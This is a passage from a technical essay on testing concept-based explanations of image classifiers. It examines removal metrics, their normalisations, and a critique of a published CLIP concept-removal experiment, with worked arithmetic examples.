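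The flip rate among initially correct inputs is the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong. In the example it is 40/760 = 5.3%, compared with an overall flip rate of 13%. One reason for such a difference is that correct predictions often have larger margins than wrong ones. The measure is useful for judging the harm a removal does, but it leaves out the explanations of wrong predictions, which a user may most want to check. It can also rest on very few inputs. Lee and colleagues' model initially got only 13 TOMATO videos right, so each lost prediction adds 7.7 percentage points.

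Comparing two classifiers on this measure can be unfair because each is tested on a different set of images, those it initially classified correctly. A more accurate classifier's set includes harder images, and its predictions on those may be easier to flip. The experimenter can avoid this by also comparing the classifiers on the images that both classified correctly.

### Dividing by the baseline

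A margin drop of 4.0 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. The obvious solution is to divide it by the baseline margin:

fraction of margin lost = (m − m′) / m

Removing the top three concepts gives 4.0/3.35, or 119%, in the concentrated version and 22% in the diffuse version. With two classes, a value above 100% means that the prediction has flipped.

The top three concepts supply 82% of the evidence, or 4.0 of the 4.85 that all the concepts contribute. The 119% is higher because it is 4.0 divided by the margin, which the constant of −1.5 reduces to 3.35. If the constant were −4.0, the margin would be 0.85 and the same removal would take away 471% of it, even though each concept's contribution would be unchanged. The fraction grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

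Dividing by a class score is worse. Adding 10 to every class's score changes no prediction or probability, but it reduces a fall of 1.8 from 36% of the original score (5.0) to 12% of the new one (15.0). ICE, one of the explanation methods Kumar and Ahuja examined, divides its error by the true class's score. In one comparison, a reconstruction trained to minimise score errors had a higher normalised error than one trained on a different objective (2.15 against 1.27), even though its average error across all classes was much smaller (0.54 against 1.97).

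Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a language model thought to carry out a particular task, usually report the fraction that remains instead of the fraction lost. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes one such measure. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit, subtract an incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's score, and divide the result by the same difference in the full model. For the concentrated classifier without its top three concepts, this would be −0.65/3.35, or −19%. Miller and colleagues found that small changes in how researchers disabled the other parts often produced very different percentages, so a percentage is hard to interpret without a description of the removal method.

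The surviving fraction can also exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit whose score difference was 3.48 times the full model's. This can happen when the disabled parts had been reducing the score difference, or when the full model's difference was small. As the researchers added more of the model's features, the ratio moved towards 1, but not steadily.

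A scale with two reference points is more stable. *A Implies B* (2024) uses one to measure the effects of interventions on a language model, which is given a logic problem in its original form and in an altered form with a different answer. The reference points are the model's average score differences on the two forms, and the scaled effects are meant to fall between 0 and 1. For concept removal, the natural reference points are the output with every concept and the output with none. Dividing the drop by the effect of removing every concept (4.0/4.85) gives the 82% directly and doesn't depend on the constant.

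### Correcting accuracy for chance

Accuracy rarely falls to zero when a classifier loses its concepts, because guessing gets some answers right. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this in ConceptSHAP. Their completeness score for a set of concepts is

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy)

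A completeness score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they are as accurate as the full model. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. If chance is 50%, the four concepts alone give an accuracy of about 88.8%. Without subtracting chance accuracy, useless concepts would seem to preserve 50/90, or 56%, of the model's performance.

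One example is a model that answers yes when an odd number of its concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, knowing all but one doesn't help predict the answer. So a set with one concept missing has a completeness of 0, and adding that concept raises it to 1. Completeness is measured for the whole set, so dividing it among the concepts requires another rule. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values, which average the gain in completeness from adding a concept over all the orders in which the concepts could be added.

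Unlike a removal test, completeness uses ConceptSHAP's extra network to convert concepts back into activations. It therefore measures how much information about the label can be recovered from the concepts, whereas a removal test shows what the existing classifier does without them. Completeness also compares accuracies, so the score can be 1 even when the two models are right about different images.

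The same correction works for removal, using the accuracy after removal instead of the accuracy with only the concepts. On Lee and colleagues' STAR questions, where chance is 25%, the corrected accuracy is 95% after random removal and −43% after top removal. A negative value means the system did worse than guessing.

How much of its above-chance accuracy a classifier keeps after a removal depends on how chance is defined. Suppose there are two classes, one containing 90% of the images, and a removal lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%. The classifier has kept 95% of its above-chance accuracy if chance means picking either class at random, but none of it if chance means always picking the larger class. When classes are this unequal, always picking the larger one is the safer baseline.

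### Subtracting the random effect

None of these corrections account for the damage that any removal would do. Subtracting the average random drop from the top-k drop does, and in the concentrated version it leaves the gap of 3.27 calculated earlier. But this difference is still in score units, so it is hard to compare across models. Dividing it by the largest difference available gives the excess fraction:

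excess fraction = (top effect − random effect) / (effect of removing all − random effect)

The ratio is 0 when removing the top concepts has no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 when it has the same effect as removing everything. In the concentrated version, the ratio is 3.27/(4.85 − 0.73), or about 0.79. In the diffuse version, it is 0 because the top and random effects are equal.

| Removing the top three concepts | Concentrated | Diffuse |
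|---|---|---|
| Margin drop | 4.00 | 0.73 |
| Probability drop | 62 points | 3 points |
| Prediction flips | yes | no |
| Fraction of baseline margin | 119% | 22% |
| Fraction of all concept contributions | 82% | 15% |
| Drop minus random drop | 3.27 | 0 |
| Excess fraction | 0.79 | 0 |

For a linear head, the excess fraction has a simple interpretation. Removing k of n concepts at random removes k/n of the total contribution on average. If the top k supply a share f of that total, dividing the numerator and denominator by the total gives

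excess fraction = (f − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

This has the same form as the completeness score, with k/n as the chance level. Three of 20 concepts would supply 15% of the total if all contributed equally, so the 82.5% in the concentrated version becomes (0.825 − 0.15)/0.85 = 0.79.

The excess fraction has the same weaknesses as the random control. Adding 480 inactive concepts to the pool lowers the chance level almost to zero, which raises the diffuse version's excess fraction from 0 to 0.14. The measure also becomes unstable as k approaches n, because removing nearly all the concepts at random has almost the same effect as removing them all. A high excess fraction doesn't make up for a small number of random draws.

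Negative contributions can push the excess fraction above 1. If three concepts contribute 2, 1 and −1.5, removing the top two lowers the margin by 3, removing a random two lowers it by 1 on average, and removing all three lowers it by only 1.5. The excess fraction is then (3 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 4. Calculated from Lee and colleagues' accuracies, the excess fraction for removing the top 5% of movement concepts is 0.78 on TOMATO but 1.43 on STAR. A value above 1 suggests that the removal left opposing evidence in place, and the experimenter should then report the effects separately.

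With a deep head, the experimenter has to directly measure the effect of removing everything at once, because the effects of separate removals may not add up to it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components in language models that become active when another component is disabled. In an experiment they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing one component at a time would then show only about 30% of what each contributes, and these drops would add up to far less than the effect of removing the components and their backups together.

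### Averaging over images

A percentage for a whole dataset can be the average of each image's ratio of drop to margin, or the ratio of the average drop to the average margin, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose one image has a margin of 4 and loses 1, and another has a margin of 0.1 and loses 0.5. Their ratios are 25% and 500%, which average 262.5%. But the average drop is 0.75 and the average margin is 2.05, so the ratio of averages is 37%.

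The ratio of averages weights each image in proportion to its baseline margin, so a few images with nearly tied predictions can't dominate it, but it mostly reflects confident predictions. An experimenter who wants every image to count equally can report the median of the individual ratios, which is less sensitive to extreme values than their average.

Dividing the average drop by the average baseline margin is safe only when all the baseline margins are positive, which they are if the margin is always measured for the predicted class. Some experimenters instead use the margin for the correct class, which is negative for misclassified images. Margins of 3 and −2.9, for example, average 0.05, so even a small average drop becomes a very large percentage. The simplest safeguard is to report the average drop and the average baseline next to any ratio.

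### Margins between pairs of classes

*Contrastive Concept Importance* measures effects on the margin between two chosen classes. The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and extracted ten concepts for each target class from its penultimate layer. They scored each concept with integrated gradients, starting from zero activations, so concepts with positive scores support the target class and those with negative scores support the other class.

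Each score is the sum of the concept's effects on the two classes. For the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses, several concepts raised both classes' scores, so much of their effect on the margin cancelled out. One concept was far more important for recognising beagles in general than for telling them from foxhounds. Another supported the foxhound, although the researchers had extracted it from images of beagles. For the beagle and the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses less, more of the concepts favoured the beagle. Measuring only the drop in the "beagle" score would not have revealed these differences.

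To test the rankings, the researchers removed the top two concepts for each of 202 class pairs and measured the lift. The lift is the change in the margin in the expected direction minus the change from removing concepts in a different order, either at random or by their general importance for the target class. The contrastive ranking had a positive lift over random removal and over general importance, most clearly for concepts that support the rival class.

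They measured the lift by projecting concept directions out of the original activations, which can also remove parts of overlapping concepts. This makes the result somewhat more informative than if they had deleted contributions directly before the linear head, where arithmetic guarantees that the ranking beats a random order. The result supports the ranking, but it can't establish concentration, because lift doesn't show how much of the margin the other eight concepts supply. Lift is also in score units, so class pairs with large effects count for more in an average across all 202 pairs.

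The researchers used a ratio to check whether the concepts were specific to a pair. They removed the top two concepts and compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else:

specificity = pair effect / (pair effect + group effect + a tiny constant)

Both effects are absolute values, so the result stays between 0 and 1, and the constant prevents division by zero. A value near 0.5 means the removal changed both contrasts about equally. Across 12 target classes, specificity tended to rise as the rival class became less similar to the target. For the beagle and the foxhound, specificity was lower when the broader group was close to them, such as dogs, which suggests that the concepts separating the two breeds also carry evidence that the animal is a dog. The ratio doesn't measure the size of either effect, since changes of 0.002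 and 0.001 give the same specificity as changes of 2 and 1 if the constant is ignored.

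## A published test examined: ten top concepts against ten random ones in CLIP

EZPC breaks CLIP's scores into concepts. To test it, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the top ten concepts for each image, then ten random ones, and counted how many predictions changed. Because EZPC's score is a plain sum, we can use simple arithmetic on their published numbers to work out some results they don't report.

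### How a CLIP score becomes a sum over concepts

CLIP contains two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. Ozdemir and colleagues explain that training on 400 million image-text pairs pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with each candidate label's vector and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

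EZPC adds a matrix A with one column per concept. The version in the test has 4,751 concepts, such as "a lizard" or "a duck call", which the language model GPT-3 had generated from the names of ImageNet classes. If v is the image's vector and t is a label's vector, both of length 1, the image's concept activations are vA and the label's are tA. The score is

f = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₇₅₁

where sⱼ is the image's activation for concept j times the label's activation for concept j.

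Each column of A starts as CLIP's vector for the concept's name. The training objective is to make EZPC's scores match CLIP's while keeping the columns close to these starting vectors. Accuracy on the classes used in training rises from 1.3% with the starting matrix to 67.5% after training, compared with 68.0% for CLIP. Training only to match CLIP closes the remaining gap, but Ozdemir and colleagues report that the concepts then drift away from their original meanings.

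### The test and its results

The test used 5,000 pictures from ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. For an image x and a class y, Ozdemir and colleagues ranked the concepts by sⱼ and subtracted the n largest terms:

f′(x, y) = f(x, y) − (sum of the n largest sⱼ for x and y)

| Concepts removed | Average score drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.0306 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.0816 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.1263 | 13.2% |
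| Top 10 | 0.2256 | 16.9% (845 images) |
| Random 10 | close to zero | 1.4% (70 images) |

Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts to make its decisions. They argue that if the concept scores merely reflected correlations, removing random concepts would have changed the predictions about as much as removing the top ones. They also think the results support their view that explanations don't need to be sparse.

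### What the sum guarantees

The score drop is the sum of the removed terms, so it must grow with n as long as those terms are positive. In any additive head, removing the top concepts must also lower the score more than removing random ones, even if every concept score reflects only a correlation. The flip rates are more informative because they also depend on the scores of the other 99 classes.

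The same predictions can also come from entirely different concepts. EZPC's score equals vAAᵀtᵀ, so it depends on A only through AAᵀ. Rotating the axes of the concept space leaves AAᵀ unchanged but can change the individual terms in the sum. Suppose there are two concepts, with activations (2, 0) for the image and (2, 1) for the label. The terms are 4 and 0, so the score is 4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the activations to about (1.41, 1.41) and (0.71, 2.12). The terms are now 1 and 3, and the score is still 4.

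A randomly rotated version of EZPC would therefore make exactly the same predictions with 4,751 meaningless concepts, and removing its top ten would still lower the score more than removing a random ten. Kumar and Ahuja propose a sanity check in which an explanation with random concepts should come out as less faithful. Repeating the removal test on a rotated version would show how much of the 16.9% flip rate depends on the named directions.

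The evidence that the trained concept directions still match their names is mixed. The average cosine similarity between a trained direction and CLIP's original vector for the same concept is 0.651, which Ozdemir and colleagues interpret as preserved meaning. But CLIP's original vectors for two different concepts have an average similarity of 0.692. By this measure, the trained direction for "a lizard" is typically no closer to CLIP's "a lizard" than CLIP's vectors for two different concepts are to each other. Ozdemir and colleagues don't report the similarity between each trained direction and the original vectors of all the other concepts, which would be a better comparison.

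Their other evidence for the names is more encouraging. The images that most strongly activate "a red background" contain a lot of red. Evidence about where concepts activate within an image covers only one species and two concepts. In photographs of the indigo bunting (a blue bird), the spot that most strongly activates "a blue-gray body" falls on the bird 96.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for "a red face".

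### How much of the score the top ten supply

About 83% of predictions stay the same when the top ten concepts are removed. One reason may be that the contributions decline very slowly down the ranking. Measured by score drop, the first concept contributes 0.031 on average, and the sixth to tenth still contribute about 0.020 each. By contrast, in the concentrated version of the invented classifier, the contributions fall from 2.0 to 0.05 within four concepts.

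An image has 490 active concepts on average, each with a term above 0.01. Based on the score drops, the top ten supply 0.2256 on average, and the other 480 must supply at least 480 × 0.01 = 4.80. The top ten therefore account for at most 4.5% of the total from active concepts. If all 490 contributed equally, any ten would account for 2%.

Images differ widely from the average. The median image has only 190 active concepts, so its top ten may supply up to about 11% of the active total, if their sum is close to the average. Ozdemir and colleagues also show the top ten terms for a picture of a drake, two of which concern croquet. Their values range from 0.019 for "a duck-like appearance" down to 0.008, which is below the threshold, so this picture has at most eight active concepts.

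These figures are strong evidence that, for an average image, a few concepts do not account for most of the class score. They are much weaker evidence about the margin, the difference between two classes' scores. Many of the 490 terms may be nearly the same for every class and so cancel in the margin. A few of the remaining terms could still decide the prediction.

The ranking orders concepts by their contribution to one class's score, so it isn't designed to find those terms. For a picture of an agama (a kind of lizard), the top ten include "a whiptail lizard", "a lizard", "a lizard-like body", "reptile", "gecko" and "iguana". These would presumably raise the scores of other lizard classes too. Removing the top ten concepts ranked by margin instead might flip considerably more than 16.9% of predictions.

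The agama's list also shows why it is hard to interpret a prediction that survives the removal. Deleting "a lizard" and "gecko" leaves any other lizard-like concepts in the sum. Across the whole vocabulary, the average cosine similarity between two trained concept directions is about 0.75, so concepts overlap heavily in what they measure. The classifier could rely heavily on the general idea of a lizard and still keep its prediction after losing ten terms that express it.

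### The random ten were mostly inactive

Ozdemir and colleagues don't report how they drew the random concepts, but they probably drew them from the full vocabulary. They almost certainly didn't draw only from the active concepts, because removing ten of those would lower the score by at least 0.10, and the drops after random removal cluster tightly around zero.

Ten concepts drawn at random from all 4,751 would include about one active concept in an average image (10 × 490/4,751 = 1.03) and 0.4 in the median image, where about two-thirds of draws would contain none. The comparison of 845 flips with 70 is therefore mostly between removing ten active concepts and removing one or none. It supports the claim that the top concepts matter more than a typical concept in the vocabulary, but not that they matter more than the hundreds of others active in the same image.

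They also don't report whether they repeated the random draw. If they drew a new set of ten concepts for each image, the 1.4% is an average over 5,000 sets, and the sampling uncertainty is small (roughly 1.1% to 1.8%). If they used one set for every image, the figure describes only those ten concepts. Either way, it doesn't show which images would flip after almost any removal.

### Which class scores fall

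The removal formula also does not specify what happens to the other classes. The list of removed concepts depends on the class as well as the image, and whether the prediction flips depends on how the predicted class compares with the other classes after the removal. There are at least three ways to carry out the removal, and they can give different results.

Suppose "red head" contributes 3.0 to the score for cardinal and 2.4 to the score for tanager, and "thick beak" contributes 2.5 to cardinal and 2.6 to tanager. The experimenter removes one concept.

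| Removal | Cardinal | Tanager | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.0 | cardinal |
| Cardinal alone loses "red head" | 2.5 | 5.0 | tanager |
| Each class loses its own top concept | 2.5 | 2.4 | cardinal |
| Both classes lose "red head" | 2.5 | 2.6 | tanager |

Only the last of these deletes a concept from the classifier. The least likely reading is that the published test lowered only the predicted class's score, because that would have flipped far more predictions. CLIP multiplies its similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a lead of 0.2256 over the runner-up would mean odds of about six billion to one. EZPC's training makes its score differences resemble CLIP's. For 83% of predictions to survive when only the predicted class lost its top ten terms, most of them would have needed very large leads, which is implausible for a classifier that is wrong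 about a third of the time.

The published numbers don't show which of the other two readings is correct. If the experiment removed each class's own top ten concepts, it didn't remove one fixed set across all classes, so the 16.9% doesn't measure how the classifier performs without such a set.

The question can't be answered from the code either, because in late March 2026 Ozdemir and colleagues' repository contained only a notice that the code was coming soon. Such details can matter a great deal. Miller and colleagues identify six ways in which removal experiments on language models often vary. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation framework unrelated to the explanation method of the same name, reports gaps of up to 44 percentage points between deletion methods.

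Ozdemir and colleagues also don't report the average score or margin before removal, so the drop of 0.2256 can't be expressed as a fraction of either. CLIP's similarities can't supply these values, because training compares scores only after a softmax, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every class's score. The average drop after random removal would be enough to recover the average score. If the random concepts were drawn uniformly from the full vocabulary, each draw removed 10/4,751 of the total score on average, so the average class score is about 475 times the average random drop.

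### From EZPC's concepts to CLIP's decisions

The test doesn't fully support the conclusion about CLIP, because it removed terms from EZPC's sum and never altered CLIP. EZPC and CLIP already disagree on about 7% of the ImageNet-100 images before any removal. That is five times the flip rate for random removal, so the published flips must be changes from EZPC's own baseline prediction. ImageNet-100 is the dataset on which the two agree most, and they disagree on about 28% of images in the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

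Ozdemir and colleagues also report a KL divergence of 0.0000061 between the two models' class probabilities, where zero means identical. The value may be this small mostly because of how they calculated the probabilities. The softmax in their training loss omits CLIP's factor of about 100. Without that factor, if all 100 similarities lie within 0.3 of each other, the most likely class gets at most 1.35 times the probability of the least likely one. When both models give all classes nearly equal probabilities, the divergence is small even if the models rank the classes differently.

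To test CLIP itself, an experimenter could project the top concepts' directions out of the image vector and let CLIP classify the result. But projection also removes part of any overlapping concept, and these concepts have an average similarity of 0.75. If two concepts with that similarity both have activation 0.1, projecting out one lowers the other to 0.1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.025. So projecting out "a lizard" could also remove most of the activation of many unrelated concepts. The experimenter would need to project out other active concepts for comparison and check how far each projection moves the image vector.

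### A redesigned test

Anyone can now run a better version of the test, because Ozdemir published EZPC's trained matrices and a set of embeddings in June 2026. This version would delete each chosen concept from every class score and report the average margin before removal. Calculating every concept's term for 5,000 images and 100 classes takes about 2.4 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Running the test with both the original ranking and a ranking by margin would show whether the high survival rate comes from the classifier or from how the concepts were chosen.

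The random concepts should come from those active in the same image. Removing ten of these would lower the class score by at least 0.10, so the top ten's drop of 0.2256 would be at most about 2.3 times as large. If removing the top ten still flipped many more predictions, that would be evidence that they matter more than other concepts the classifier is using. For images with fewer than ten active concepts, like the drake, the experimenter could draw from the 200 concepts with the largest terms instead.

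The published totals don't show which of the 845 flipped images had fragile predictions, but repeating the random draw 100 times for each image would. Some of these images may have had two nearly tied classes and would flip after most random removals of active concepts. Others may flip only when the top ten concepts are removed, and only these support the explanation.

One hint that near-ties matter is that removing the first concept flips 5.9% of predictions, while the sixth to tenth add only about 0.7 points each, even though each lowers the score by about two-thirds as much as the first. Matched noise could test this explanation. The experimenter would add Gaussian noise with the same expected squared size as the removal, but only to the activations of the removed concepts, because noise spread over all 4,751 concepts would barely affect any margin. If the noise flips the same images as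 removing the top concept does, their predictions were probably close to flipping anyway.

A second noise condition could add noise to CLIP's image vector before multiplying it by A. The vector has 1,024 numbers in this version of CLIP, so the 4,751 concept activations computed from it can't all vary independently. Adding noise to the vector always gives a combination of activations that some vector could produce, whereas adding noise to each activation separately almost never does.

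The removal curve should also continue well beyond ten concepts, which are only 2% of those active in an average image. Removing 30, 100 and 300 concepts, both highest-ranked first and in random order, would show how many it takes to flip half the predictions. If 20 are enough, the classifier depends on fairly few concepts, but if it takes 300, no list short enough to read could account for most of its decisions. SMX, a software package for explaining models of spectral data, similarly removes progressively more of the input and uses 100 random rankings by default. The curve should stop before the last concept is removed, because EZPC's score has no constant and every class would then tie at zero.

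Finally, the experimenter should keep only the top ten concepts and delete the other 4,741. This tests whether the ten are sufficient, which removing them can't show. The test needs its own control, because concepts chosen for their contributions to one class will tend to favour that class. As a control, the experimenter could keep only the ten concepts that contribute most to the runner-up class. If the prediction then switches to the runner-up in most images, ten concepts can produce whichever answer they are selected for, and preserving the original prediction would be weak evidence that its own top ten explain it.

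## When the results support reliance on a small, meaningful subset

A large gap between top-k and random removal shows that a classifier depends more on its top concepts than on the others in the pool. Separate tests are needed to show whether the top concepts could support the prediction alone, whether the unit named "crest" responds to crests, and whether removal missed important concepts because others could take their place.

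### Keeping only the top concepts

A keep-only test deletes every concept except the top k. In the concentrated version of the invented classifier, the top three concepts contribute 4.0, so keeping only those gives a margin of 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the prediction stays the same. In the diffuse version, three concepts contribute only 0.73, so the margin is about −0.77 and the prediction changes.

The concentrated version needs only the largest of the three concepts, which gives a margin of 0.5 by itself, whereas the diffuse version needs seven concepts. The smallest k that preserves the prediction is therefore more informative than a pass or fail at one value of k.

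With a linear head, the keep-only margin follows from the removal margin. If the constant is b, all the concepts contribute T and the top k contribute S, then removing the top k leaves b + T − S and keeping only the top k gives b + S. These add up to 2b + T, which is the baseline margin plus the constant, so

keep-only margin = baseline margin + constant − removal margin

For the concentrated version, this gives 3.35 − 1.5 + 0.65 = 2.5. The keep-only test therefore adds no information about a linear head's contributions, but it shows whether they outweigh the constant. The formula fails for most deep heads, so the experimenter has to run both tests.

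The top k concepts can also be sufficient when other concepts would work just as well. If the diffuse version's constant were 0, any one of its 20 concepts would preserve the prediction while supplying only 5% of the evidence. The experimenter should therefore also test keeping only k random concepts. In the concentrated version, with its original constant, three random concepts preserve the prediction in 188 of the 1,140 possible draws (16%). In the diffuse version with a constant of 0, any three would preserve it, so the test would not distinguish the top three from the rest.

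### Insertion curves

An insertion curve repeats the keep-only test for every k. The experimenter sets all the concepts to zero, restores them in order of importance and records the accuracy after each one. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) used insertion and deletion curves to compare ways of finding concepts. Their own method, also called FACE, uses non-negative matrix factorisation as CRAFT does, but adds a penalty when the rebuilt activations lead to different predictions from the original ones. Without this penalty, rebuilding can change many predictions. CRAFT's rebuilt activations gave the right class for only 40% of a set of photographs of trains that the network had classified perfectly from the original activations.

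The researchers extracted 25 concepts per class and tested them on images the network had classified correctly. The table shows their results for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the CelebA task sorts celebrity portraits into four classes, including grey hair and wearing a hat.

| | Insertion: ICE | Insertion: CRAFT | Insertion: FACE | Deletion: ICE | Deletion: CRAFT | Deletion: FACE |
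|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

Higher is better in every column, but papers define the deletion score in opposite directions. A steep fall gives a high score in Bhusal and colleagues' paper, which measures the area above the accuracy curve, and a low score in *A Holistic Approach*, which measures the area below its curve. Anyone comparing deletion scores across papers has to check which area each paper measures.

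FACE's insertion scores are close to the maximum, which is about 0.98 with 25 concepts because the area under the curve includes the rise in accuracy from zero concepts to one. For FACE to reach 0.969 on ImageNet, accuracy after restoring a single concept must have averaged roughly 70% or more. This is good evidence that very few of FACE's concepts are enough to recover the predicted class. It is weaker evidence for the ranking, because all 25 concepts come from images of one class and many of them may favour that class. Restoring the concepts in random order would show how much the ranking adds.

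Concentration depends on the chosen concepts as well as on the network. The same ResNet-34 has a deletion score of 0.484 with ICE's concepts and 0.891 with FACE's. FACE's penalty favours concepts that reproduce the network's predictions, which may concentrate much of the evidence for a class in one direction. In the extreme case, that direction could match the class's weights. Reliance would then be perfectly concentrated, but the direction might mean only "looks like a golf ball". Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well people understand FACE's concepts.

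On CelebA, FACE has a high insertion score and a much lower deletion score. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that a few concepts are enough to choose between four classes, but that deleting them may not fully disrupt the prediction. However, CelebA's higher chance accuracy probably explains most of the difference in deletion scores between CelebA and ImageNet. With every concept deleted, the head gives the same answer for every image, which is right for about a quarter of the CelebA images. If accuracy fell to 25% after one deletion and stayed there, the deletion score would be only 0.72. On ImageNet, where accuracy can fall to about zero, the equivalent score is 0.96. FACE's deletion scores are 88% of the CelebA figure and 93% of the ImageNet figure.

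### When insertion is deletion run backwards

An insertion curve adds evidence only if it tests combinations of concepts that the deletion curve did not. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, report both curves for an experiment that removes one concept gradually. They take a layer's activations F and calculate D, the part that lies along the concept's direction and exceeds the average level in random images. As t rises from 0 to 1, the two curves use

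deletion: F − tD

insertion: F − (1 − t)D

The insertion curve is the deletion curve in reverse. For example, insertion at t = 0.3 uses F − 0.7D, which deletion uses at t = 0.7. De Santis and colleagues point this out and include the insertion curve only for completeness.

The deletion and insertion scores are computed from the same area, though they can look like two separate results. For the concepts ranked most important in one ResNet-50, the deletion score is 14.23 (lower is better here) and the insertion score is 4.23 (higher is better). The insertion score is the deletion score minus the class score after full deletion, so that class score must average 10.00.

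FACE's curves don't have this problem. At k = 3, its deletion curve uses the 22 lowest-ranked concepts and its insertion curve uses the top three. Restoring the concepts in the reverse of their deletion order would have put the same combinations on both curves.

### Redundant concepts

When a prediction survives top-k removal, as 83% of EZPC's did, other concepts may have taken over. Suppose the concepts "crest" and "pointed head feathers" always have the same activation, and the head computes the margin as

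3 × (the larger of the two activations) − 1.5

The other 18 concepts have no effect. With both activations at 1, the margin is 1.5. Removing either concept alone leaves the margin unchanged, as in the earlier example with "crest" and "red head", but removing both lowers it to −1.5. Removing two concepts at random would rarely reveal this, because only one of the 190 possible pairs contains both. The keep-only test reveals it immediately, because keeping either concept preserves the full margin.

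Redundancy also protects a prediction against noise. If both activations receive independent noise with σ = 1, the prediction flips only when both fall below 0.5, which happens in 9.5% of draws. If the head used only one of the concepts, the prediction would flip in 31% of draws.

Group removal deletes related concepts together. The experimenter can group concepts by how often they activate on the same images, how similar their directions are, or what their names mean. For the agama in the EZPC test, one group could hold every lizard-like concept in the vocabulary. As with top-k removal, the control should delete the same number of active concepts from outside the group. The experimenter should choose the groups before running the test, because most predictions will flip if the experimenter tries enough groups.

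### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Instead of choosing groups in advance, the experimenter can search for sets of concepts that change the prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define two kinds of set:

- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose deletion changes the prediction.
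- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction whichever other concepts are deleted.

Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of either would do the same job. A prediction can have many minimal sets of different sizes.

In the concentrated version of the invented classifier, the top three concepts are the smallest set that flips the prediction, and no other set of three flips it. In the diffuse version, the smallest sets that flip the prediction have 14 concepts, and any of the 38,760 possible sets of 14 does so. Reporting both the size and the number of the smallest flipping sets shows whether a short list is a good summary or an arbitrary selection.

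Every preserving set must share at least one concept with every flipping set. Otherwise, deleting the flipping set would leave the preserving set intact, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. In the concentrated version, the largest concept alone preserves the prediction, and so do the second and third together. Any flipping set must therefore include the largest concept and at least one of the second and third. Canizales and colleagues use this relationship to speed up their search.

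If the classifier has a linear head, the experimenter can find the smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction without checking every subset, which would take over a million tests for 20 concepts. For each rival class, the experimenter deletes concepts in order of their contribution to the margin over that rival, largest first, until the margin turns negative. The experimenter then picks the smallest of the resulting sets.

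Deep heads have no such general shortcut. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they can check each set with a single run of the head. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when some concepts count against the predicted class. Suppose three concepts contribute 2, 1 and −1.5 to the margin and the constant is 0. Keeping only the second gives a margin of 1, but also restoring the third lowers it to −0.5.

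A small sufficient set may also have little to do with the object in the picture. Keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction for some ship images, and keeping "forest" was enough for some deer images. The classifiers may have learned to use typical backgrounds. But Canizales and colleagues note that deleting a concept can also change the strength of others, and the units may not measure harbours and forests.

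### Whether the units match their names

A classifier can rely heavily on a unit whose label is wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested models that add a concept layer and a new head to an existing network. For comparison, they replaced the concept layer with meaningless directions, drawn at random from a normal distribution and scaled to length 1, and trained only a sparse linear head on the results. They ran this test on birds, everyday objects and synthetic shapes.

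With more random directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a concept layer. Models with trained concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. A model with meaningless concepts can therefore still be accurate, just as it can score well on some of the faithfulness measures that Kumar and Ahuja checked.

The head can succeed because enough random directions preserve the information in the original activations. Suppose a network has activations (3, 1) and computes its margin as the first minus the second, which gives 2. Two arbitrary directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), turn the activations into the scores 2.6 and 1.8. A head with weights −0.2 and 1.4 then gives

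−0.2 × 2.6 + 1.4 × 1.8 = 2

The same weights recover the margin for any activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random projections are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly, even if the network has many more than m units.

Suppose somebody labels the second score "striped wing". Removing it lowers the margin from 2 to −0.52 and flips the prediction, while removing the other score raises the margin to 2.52. Keeping only "striped wing" preserves the prediction. The score passes both tests, and the classifier depends on it, but its label is arbitrary.

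The researchers used synthetic images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture to measure how well trained concepts matched their names. They compared the model's trained head with an ideal head that applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the concept scores mean what their names suggest, the ideal head should also classify the images well.

| Training data for the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, ideal head |
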